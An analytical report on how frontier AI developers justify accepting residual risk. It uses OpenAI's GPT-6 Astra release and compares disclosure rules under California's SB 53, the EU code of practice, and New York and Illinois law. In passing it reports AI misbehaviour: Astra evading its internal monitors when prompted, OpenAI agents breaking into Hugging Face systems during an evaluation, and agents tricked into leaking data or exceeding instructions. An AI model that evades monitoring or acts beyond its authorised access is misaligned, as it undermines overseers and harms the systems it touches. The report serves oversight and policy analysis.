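# Disclosure and External Verification of Developers' Reasons for Accepting Frontier AI Risk

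## What a developer has to justify when it releases a model

Before each release, the companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose ones) decide whether the danger that remains after their precautions is small enough to accept. They publish some of their reasons. Auditors, regulators, researchers and journalists who want to know whether the decision was sound have to start from those reasons and whatever else they can obtain.

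On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In the announcement, *Safety overview* (2026), it rated the model's cybersecurity capability "Critical", the highest level it has defined and one that none of its earlier models had reached. This rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days earlier, OpenAI had explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was going ahead because it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

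To agree with that, a reader would need to know what counts as severe harm, how likely it is with the safeguards running, how reliable those safeguards are, and how small a chance of harm OpenAI considers small enough. It would also help to know who made the decision and what would make them reverse it.

### The basic terms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines "Critical" as a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A model meets the threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release, but the framework does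 not forbid releasing it. A Critical rating therefore does not mean that OpenAI has judged the model too dangerous to release.

Safeguards are measures that reduce risk. Astra's include training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that scan conversations, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, limits on who can use its most advanced cyber abilities, and security for the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place.

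Residual risk is a property of a deployment more than of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 92% of test requests for proof-of-concept exploits with access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted security defenders, and 2.4% without it. An assessment of Astra's risk therefore has to specify which deployment it covers.

An acceptance criterion is the rule or level against which the developer judges residual risk. Ideally the developer commits to it in advance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) explained that this prevents a company from loosening its tolerance when a deployment decision comes up. A safety margin is an allowance for error that the developer adds when comparing its risk estimate with the criterion.

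A developer's acceptability justification is its stated reasons for judging the residual risk low enough. Older industries use something similar called a safety case, which British nuclear power regulators introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It also warns of "paper safety", which means writing a safety case to rubber-stamp a conclusion. Its main criticism of safety cases for frontier AI is that the argument tends to start too late. It points out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because no crashes were seen in testing.

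### Capability, remaining risk and acceptability

People often conflate claims about what the model can do, how much risk remains, and whether that much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's sentence about Astra contains the last two claims and depends on the first.

The model's capabilities are a question of fact, to be answered by testing. In one assessment by OpenAI's experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested other targets and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Careful people could disagree about what these results show, but better tests would narrow the disagreement.

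How much risk remains is also a question of fact, but it is much harder to answer because it depends on what attackers will try and how the safeguards perform against them. OpenAI did publish that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model out of refusing. If an attacker had ten independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This is not a forecast, because real tries are not independent, and the classifiers and account bans behind the refusals are there to catch what gets through. To turn a refusal rate into a risk estimate, someone has to estimate how many people will try, how often the later safeguards will stop them, whether the help they get is enough to mount a serious attack, and how much damage would follow.

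Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on values. If everyone agreed that a release carried a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills thousands of people, no further test would show whether to go ahead. A hospital that might be attacked and a software company that would find its own bugs faster could disagree about the release even if both had the facts right. CSET noted that under the EU's rules, developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, although risk tolerance may vary among the people affected.

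Developers also make a value judgment when they decide which harms to count. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California and EU law, covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The same evidence could justify a release under the first threshold but not under the second.

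### The parts of a complete justification

The best existing template is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the "EU code" for short), which is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign it agree to justify in detail why they accept a model's risks, including the safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how they reached the decision. The components of this justification, together with the comparisons that developers often rely on, make seven things to look for.

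1. The acceptance criterion. What rule did the developer apply, and when did it write the rule down? Under the EU code, developers define measurable risk tiers, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For Astra the rule was that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's framework leaves it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, to assess whether they do.

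2. The risk estimate. How likely is severe harm, and how bad would it be? OpenAI named two routes to harm from Astra: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorized actions. Each needs its own estimate, since evidence about blocking criminals says little about whether the model stays within its instructions.

3. The credit taken for safeguards. How much lower does the developer take the risk to be because of its safeguards, and on what evidence? OpenAI counts monitoring of Astra's written reasoning among its protections. It also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers tell it to. A good justification would show how much that finding reduced the credit for monitoring.

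4. The margin for error. The EU code lists the things a margin should allow for: capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. OpenAI's published example of a margin is its practice of treating a model as over a capability threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. This guards against underrating the model. It does nothing about overrating the safeguards, which need a margin of their own.

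5. Any comparison with other models, or appeal to benefits. Five of the seven points in OpenAI's safety overview compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and four of the five comparisons are favorable. Yet a model can beat its predecessor on refusals and still leave more risk behind, because it can do more when a refusal fails. Comparisons with competitors raise a different problem. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that OpenAI judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, admits the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Benefits, such as helping defenders patch flaws, are a legitimate consideration, but they change the claim from "the risk is low" to "the risk is worth it", and the developer should say which one it is making.

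6. Who decided, and on what advice. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leadership approves or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees. The group may seek independent expert opinion but does not have to.

7. The conditions under which the conclusion would lapse. Further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better way of testing can each undo a justification that was sound on release day. A developer that names such conditions beforehand gives outsiders something definite to watch for.

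The date of the criterion matters especially in Astra's case. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, it would halt further development until it had specified the safeguard and security standards for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model got there. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By then it had another reason for caution, because its agents had compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, described a two-week pause in some training, stricter controls, and a plan to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already in progress. OpenAI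 released Astra 16 days later. This doesn't make the decision wrong, and the pauses suggest that OpenAI took the finding seriously. But anyone checking the decision has to establish which standards for Critical models OpenAI applied, and whether it settled them before or after it saw the results.

### The documents and who can read them

Any single public document may leave out some of the seven parts, because developers spread them over several kinds of document, some of which outsiders never see.

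| Document | What it is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's standing policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to proceed. Acceptance criteria and capability thresholds normally belong here. | The public, though the version a developer gives the EU may be fuller |
| System card | The document released with a model that reports its tests, known risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. | The public |
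| Capability and safeguards reports | Internal papers for the people who decide. At OpenAI one covers test results; the other covers safeguards and includes an assessment of residual risk. | Company decision-makers; outsiders get summaries at most |
| Risk report | A document that argues for a conclusion about the level of risk from a developer's models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes these periodically. | The public, in the published version |
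| Model Report | The report that signatories of the EU code prepare for each covered model, with their reasons for proceeding. | The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these developers; the public may get a summary |
| Transparency report | The document that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, requires before a new frontier model is deployed. A system card can serve as one. | The public |

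The AI Office receives the European Model Report with no redactions except any that national security law requires, while the Californian transparency report is a public document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework nonetheless treats "Model Report" and "Transparency Report" as two names for the same thing.

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of Astra's system card as a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report that informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The company left out details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason, but it means the public can't read the document the decision-makers used.

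### Disclosure, verification and contestation

Disclosure means the developer states its reason. Verification means someone, preferably from outside the developer, checks the evidence for that reason. Contestation means someone can challenge the conclusion and the developer must then answer the challenge, change something, or face a penalty.

A developer can disclose a lot of information that no outsider has verified. On September 22, nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. The scores didn't concern cyber risk, and OpenAI deserves some credit for logging the correction publicly, but the original scores had looked as reliable as any others in the card. Outsiders can also verify claims with little public disclosure, as when a regulator examines a confidential report and the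 public never learns what it found. CSET criticized the EU code for allowing this, because signatories have to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions.

Verification can check only the factual parts of a justification. An external reviewer with full access could confirm every test result and agree with OpenAI's estimate of the residual risk, and still think the company had no right to impose that much risk on other people. More evidence would not settle that disagreement. People other than the developer would need a way to contest the decision and have a say in how much risk is too much.

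## What California and the EU require developers to disclose

Nobody can properly contest a release decision without knowing the reasons for it. California's SB 53 and the EU code largely determine which reasons developers of frontier models have to give, and to whom. The EU code requires developers to give their reasons to the regulator. These reasons mostly stay confidential, though developers are free to publish everything they submit. California requires developers to publish summaries of their test results, but not an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

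### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, the copy of the statute in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). A smaller company that releases a frontier model has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and conditions of use.

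Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. If a developer trained a model with Critical-level hacking ability using less compute than the threshold, it would owe no transparency report for that model. Outsiders also can't confirm whether a model exceeds the threshold unless the developer publishes its training compute. The legislature seems to have anticipated some of these problems, because it told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

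The risk assessments that large developers must summarize concern "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
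- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

The cyberattack item has a gap that matters for a model like GPT-6 Astra. On a literal reading, a criminal group that steered a model through each step of an attack on a hospital network would be providing human oversight, so the definition would exclude the attack however many people it hurt. SB 53 may therefore not require anyone to assess some of the malicious use that OpenAI was worried about. A long series of smaller attacks wouldn't count either, even if together they cost far more than $1 billion.

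### What California requires developers to publish

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that addresses ten topics. The topics most relevant to an acceptance criterion are the capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, and how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

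This review of safeguards is the closest SB 53 comes to an acceptability judgment, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" the review. It doesn't have to name a level of risk that would stop a release or explain why the level it tolerates is low enough. A developer could probably comply by stating in its framework that a committee of senior leaders considers the safeguards and decides whether they are adequate.

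A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. For Astra, an auditor could look for these documents, because OpenAI had announced before the release that it would revise its framework. But a company could apparently change its rule, release a model under the new rule, and publish the rule and the justification a few weeks later.

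A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. In the report, a large developer must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Deployment doesn't include in-house use or giving outsiders a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it, so a company can run a model internally for months before it must publish the report.

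Because these are summaries, the developer can leave out test questions, transcripts and full scores. It must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but that item does not require it to publish their conclusions. None of the four items requires the developer to give its reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI's refusal and exploit rates for Astra are the kind of result that SB 53 requires, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to state that the safeguards were sufficient or to explain why. The law requires a "justification" when a developer changes its framework or redacts a document, but not when it releases a model.

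The redaction rule permits developers to remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but the statute doesn't require them to give it to the state. The rule is also weaker than it seems, because a developer writing a summary can usually leave out a detail without redacting anything, and then it doesn't have to explain the omission.

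SB 53's rule on false statements is more useful. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. The rule covers blog posts as well as system cards, but it exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to argue that its residual risk is acceptable, but a developer that does so takes on some legal risk if the argument is misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to say less about why it accepts the risk.

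In California, a developer has a duty to justify a release only if it writes that duty into its own framework. Large developers must comply with their frameworks, so one that promises to publish its reasons for each release must do so or face a civil penalty.

Some information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The statute also doesn't expressly authorize the office to demand the assessment behind a summary.

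These rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in in July. The two models responsible were still in internal testing, and the incident triggered no disclosure duty, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The public found out because OpenAI revealed it. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but these involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody could easily fall outside all of these categories.

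### What developers promise under the EU code

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the EU code or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other appropriate means. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, a month before Astra's release.

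California's statute is mostly about what developers publish, whereas the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) focuses on whether risk is acceptable. The chapter covers "systemic" risks and sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage. Signatories identify these risks through a prescribed process and must include those specified in an appendix.

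Under Measure 4.1, a developer describes and justifies in its framework how it will determine whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It normally uses measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and applies them with a safety margin. Suppose a company sets a cyber tier at success in 50% of attempts on a simulated corporate network, and its model succeeds in 40%. If the company adds a margin of 15 percentage points for abilities that its testers may have failed to draw out, the adjusted score is 55%, and the company has to apply that tier's safeguards.

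Developers choose the tiers, the size of the margin, and the acceptable level of risk. They must explain to the AI Office why their tiers and other criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, which limits how lax their choices can be. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. This forecast later helps show whether a company saw a dangerous capability coming and had time to prepare for it.

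The code also makes it harder for companies to write the criterion after seeing the results. A developer's framework must have final approval at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. But developers can update their frameworks later if they explain the changes in a dated changelog, and the code doesn't make clear whether an update must also be two weeks old before a release can rely on it.

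Under Measure 4.2, a developer may develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined under the criterion that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or the developer can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to take steps such as restricting access, withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The developer makes this determination itself, and the measure doesn't require the AI Office to agree before a release.

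Measure 7.2 requires developers to justify in detail, in the Model Report, why they accept the risks. The justification must cover the safety margins, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and how the decision was made, including whether outsiders' advice informed it. OpenAI's published sentence about Astra would fall well short of this. The company would have to explain what made the safeguards sufficient and how wrong its estimates could be before the safeguards were no longer sufficient.

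Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with how it ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how people performed on the same tasks. The developer must also estimate each risk and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full abilities. An auditor with this comparison could see how much the developer thinks its safeguards reduce the risk. The code allows the estimate to be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number, so even the AI Office may never receive a probability.

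For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples can show what a test looks like but are too few to reliably reveal an uncommon fault. If graders had marked 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of those errors. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 samples. The AI Office can request more samples, and the developer must include any other transcripts that materially informed its view of a risk.

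Measure 7.7 requires the AI Office to have the almost unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not contain the test results. For a model released on September 3, as Astra was, the AI Office could receive the reasons three weeks before the test results, while customers were already using the model.

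Developers must also keep the report current. Under Measure 7.6, they update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification, for example because one of the failure conditions they stated has occurred or because they have given the model new tools. Serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model also count, so the Hugging Face break-in, which triggered no duty under SB 53, could plausibly require an update to the report on a similar OpenAI model already on sale. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must update the report before releasing the change. A developer's most capable models need a new report at least every six months, unless they have not changed, a stronger model will follow within a month, or they qualify as at least as safe as an approved reference model.

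The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the developer decides first. A required Model Report summary needs to cover only the assessment results and safeguards, at a high level, and not the justification, the safety margin or the failure conditions. Developers may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

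Article 78 of the AI Act sets confidentiality rules for what the AI Office receives. These rules restrict what officials can do with a developer's report, but they don't stop the developer from publishing it. The code lists "a publicly accessible link" as one way to deliver a Model Report. A journalist can reasonably ask a developer why it has not published at least its reasons for proceeding.

### Who receives each part of the justification

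The table compares the two regimes on the seven parts of a complete justification, the test results behind it, and risks from the developer's own use of the model. "Nobody" means the developer is not required to give that part to anyone outside the company, though it may choose to.

| Part | What SB 53 requires | Who receives it | What the EU code requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
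| Acceptance criterion | Capability thresholds and how the company reviews its safeguards, but no acceptable level of risk | The public | Risk tiers or other criteria, with reasons for them | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Risk estimate | Summaries of risk assessments, with no set form of estimate | The public | Probability and severity of harm, which may be qualitative | AI Office; the public may get a high-level description |
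| Credit taken for safeguards | Nothing specific | Nobody | A comparison of risk with safeguards and with the model at its full abilities | AI Office |
| Margin for error | Nothing | Nobody | Details of the safety margins | AI Office |
| Comparison with other models, or appeal to benefits | Nothing | Nobody | How the model differs from the developer's others, and a full case if the developer claims an exemption for a similarly safe model; nothing specific on benefits | AI Office |
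| Who decided, and on what advice | General governance practices and the extent of third-party involvement | The public | How the company made this decision, and whether outsiders informed it | AI Office |
| Conditions under which the conclusion would lapse | Only what would trigger a framework update or a new transparency report | The public | The foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | AI Office |
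| Test results | Summaries | The public | All relevant results, with at least five random samples per evaluation | AI Office; the public may get a high-level description |
| Risk from internal use | Summaries of any assessments | Office of Emergency Services | How the developer uses the model, including to build or test other models | AI Office |

A developer can therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still leave readers unable to reconstruct why it accepted the risk. Readers can see some of the results, but a critic has to guess at the argument before trying to rebut it. OpenAI's use of "Model Report" and "Transparency Report" as synonyms matters because a document that satisfied SB 53 could leave out everything in Measure 7.2. Even if a public system card contains no justification, the AI Office may have received one.

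There are good reasons to keep parts of a Model Report confidential. Transcripts of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and developers may be more candid about weak safeguards when only a regulator will read the report. These reasons are much weaker for the acceptance criterion and the safety margin. If a company disclosed that it had added 15 points to its model's score before comparing it with a tier, an attacker would learn almost nothing useful, but an outside expert could argue that the company should have added 30.

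*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify what they claim. The text of the statute provides more clearly for the companies' role than for government verification. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices still to be made. More detailed frameworks could reveal more of the developers' reasoning, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to write rules about their contents.

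### Amendments, and the laws in New York and Illinois

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have changed SB 53's disclosure duties. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considered it a mistake that the law had not covered the OpenAI incident, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The AI laws that followed in September dealt with other matters. Two of them set criteria for independent verification organizations and create a registry of AI auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor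 of California, 2026) highlights measures on workplace decisions, medical judgment, watermarks and gene synthesis, among other topics.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) requires the same transparency report as California, so it also doesn't require developers to argue that the risk is acceptable. However, large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law, must approve any alternative to quarterly reporting on internal use. The office may also write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It might therefore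 be able to require developers to argue that the risk is acceptable without a new statute, whereas the Californian office has no comparable power.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require annual independent audits of compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate start date for the transparency report, which would therefore be required from 2027, even though it has to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028.

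The Illinois report otherwise has the same contents as California's, but its summaries must be machine-readable. The audit adds more, because the auditor sees the unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the developer's own framework, and assesses its internal controls, so a developer could pass by following a framework that never specifies how much risk is too much.

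## Finding the stated reason in published documents

Neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, so readers have to look for the reason in whatever the company chose to publish. It may be a single sentence. OpenAI's statement that the remaining risk from GPT-6 Astra was low enough appears in a blog post and, in different words, partway through section 10 of the system card. The seven-point safety overview, which is probably the part most people read, came out two days after the blog post and doesn't include that statement. In it, OpenAI described what the model can do, how it compares with GPT-5.6 Sol and which protections it had added.

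Once readers have found the sentence, they need to work out what kind of reason it gives, because different reasons need different evidence.

### Four types of reason

A developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, that the safeguards are sufficient, that the model adds little to existing risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk.

OpenAI used the capability argument for Astra's most extreme biological risks. It considers a model Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can take a biological threat through the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In the system card, OpenAI reports four tests of related skills, and Astra scored below the threshold on each. It scored 0.528 on predicting whether altered versions of a virus's protein shell would package properly, where the threshold was 0.600.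 Its best score on predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

This type of reason is the easiest to check, because the reader can compare a score with a threshold. Its weak point is the origin of the threshold. Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds, which it calls preliminary, using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to set thresholds in advance, but the card gives no dates for the new ones, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI chose them before seeing Astra's scores.

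OpenAI also used the capability argument for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models added to the same card on September 22, 2026. On a test using recently disclosed software flaws, Sol wrote working exploits in at most 5.5% of cases and Luna in none, compared with 31.5% for Astra. The Safety Advisory Group judged this and other evidence sufficient to recommend classifying both models as below Critical in cybersecurity. The text gives no score that would have indicated Critical capability. The argument for Sol seems to rest largely on the fact that it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical.

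When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI gave this reason for releasing Astra despite its Critical cyber rating. The Preparedness Framework breaks the argument into smaller claims that a reader can look for. Against malicious users, OpenAI can claim that the model won't give them the help they need, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model (one that pursues something other than what its developer or user intended), OpenAI can claim that the model can't act on its own, that its values or its obedience to instructions keep it within bounds, that oversight will catch it, or that the system around it leaves it no way to cause harm. For Astra, OpenAI made all three claims about malicious users. For misalignment, it relied mainly on the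 model's training, with monitoring as a second layer. It could not plausibly claim that Astra can't act on its own, because the Critical rating is about hacking without human help.

A more informative example of the safeguards argument is OpenAI's reason for releasing "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, on September 29. Human testers tried to trick the agents into leaking data or exceeding their instructions. OpenAI then tightened the rules on when the agents must ask for confirmation, but acknowledged that some vulnerabilities remained. It considered the release appropriate because attacks typically took significant setup, needed either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often difficult to reproduce. Readers can see from this what was still wrong and why OpenAI was willing to tolerate it. A critic could reply that a thief with thousands of potential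 victims doesn't need an attack to work every time. The potential harm is much smaller than the harm from a Critical cyber model, but OpenAI explained its decision about dots better than its decision about Astra.

The claim that a model adds little risk depends heavily on what the developer compares it with. OpenAI uses two baselines with opposite effects. Its High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so newer models from competitors can't make OpenAI's model look harmless by comparison. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, the Preparedness Framework tells it to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. Because this second baseline moves with competitors' releases, each dangerous release can make the next one easier to justify.

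OpenAI did not give this as its reason for releasing Astra. The framework would have required OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards because of a competitor, and it made no such announcement. Baseline risk could still have influenced the decision, since the group is supposed to consider it every time. The card's account of the safeguards doesn't show how much weight baseline risk had.

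A developer that justifies a risk by its benefits concedes that the risk may be substantial. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's August 7 notice about Astra, says that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. This thinking clearly shaped Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders. Access through the program raises the share of simulated attack exercises that Astra completes from 7.4% to 76.9%, and granting that access makes sense only if the help to defenders is worth some added danger. But OpenAI has not argued that Astra's benefits outweigh its risks, and benefits are not among the four things on which the framework tells the Safety Advisory Group to base its decision. If OpenAI accepted a higher risk from Astra because of the benefits, it did so for a reason that its written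 procedure doesn't mention.

A single release often needs several of these reasons. Astra's capabilities were below the High threshold in AI self-improvement, so OpenAI needed no safeguards argument there. In biology, it relied on the model's low capability for new threats and on safeguards for known ones. In cybersecurity, it relied only on safeguards. A reader should therefore record the reason for each risk separately, because a single statement about the whole model can make the cybersecurity decision seem as well supported as the biology one.

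### How to search the documents

The quickest way to find the reason is to search for the decision and read the text around it. Useful search terms are "sufficient", "acceptable", "residual", "appropriate", "minimize" and "determined" for claims about safeguards, and "baseline", "marginal" and "counterfactual" for claims that a model adds little risk. In Astra's card, the decision is in the introduction to the safeguards section.

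The stated reason may also be in an appendix. OpenAI's reasons for releasing Sol, Luna and dots are all in appendices to the Astra card, and a copy of the card downloaded on release day would include none of them. The reason may also depend on another document. OpenAI states that Sol and Luna have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, so anyone checking whether those safeguards are sufficient has to read the GPT-5.6 card too.

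A dated copy is worth saving because developers can change the evidence after the decision. The change log for Astra's card lists revisions on September 9, 22 and 29. The September 9 revision expanded the caveats about the alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This is an important limitation on one of the two main arguments for releasing Astra, and the card did not include it on release day.

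### What OpenAI wrote about Astra's remaining risk

On August 18, OpenAI wrote in its post on pacing development that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On September 1, it justified the release in *Path to Astra* by concluding that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm "under our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI thus cited a framework that it had described two weeks earlier as too narrow. It may have applied stricter standards than the framework contains, and its posts describe a lot of new security work.

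The September 1 post also contains the closest thing to a specific rule for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also rapidly detect and contain any unauthorized harmful actions by the model itself. The standard is demanding, but OpenAI published it only two days before the release.

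In the system card, OpenAI describes a more modest aim for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. OpenAI thinks that some will probably exist for any model built on deep learning, so it tries to ensure that attackers need considerable time and effort to find them. This doesn't prevent every attack. A teenager might give up after a week, but an intelligence agency could assign a team for months. OpenAI includes well-resourced attackers in its threat model, so it should have explained how much time and effort is enough to stop them.

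The Preparedness Framework could have made "sufficient" more precise. Under it, OpenAI is supposed to identify a measure of how well each safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold", in effect a pass mark. The card has many measurements, but readers need the pass marks to interpret them. For example, on conversations drawn from real use, Astra averaged 0.970 for cyber safety, where 1 means safe behavior throughout, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.983. Astra's lower score may not matter much, because it did better than Sol in the most realistic simulated tasks, at 0.997 against 0.985. But the card does not give the score at which OpenAI would have delayed the release.

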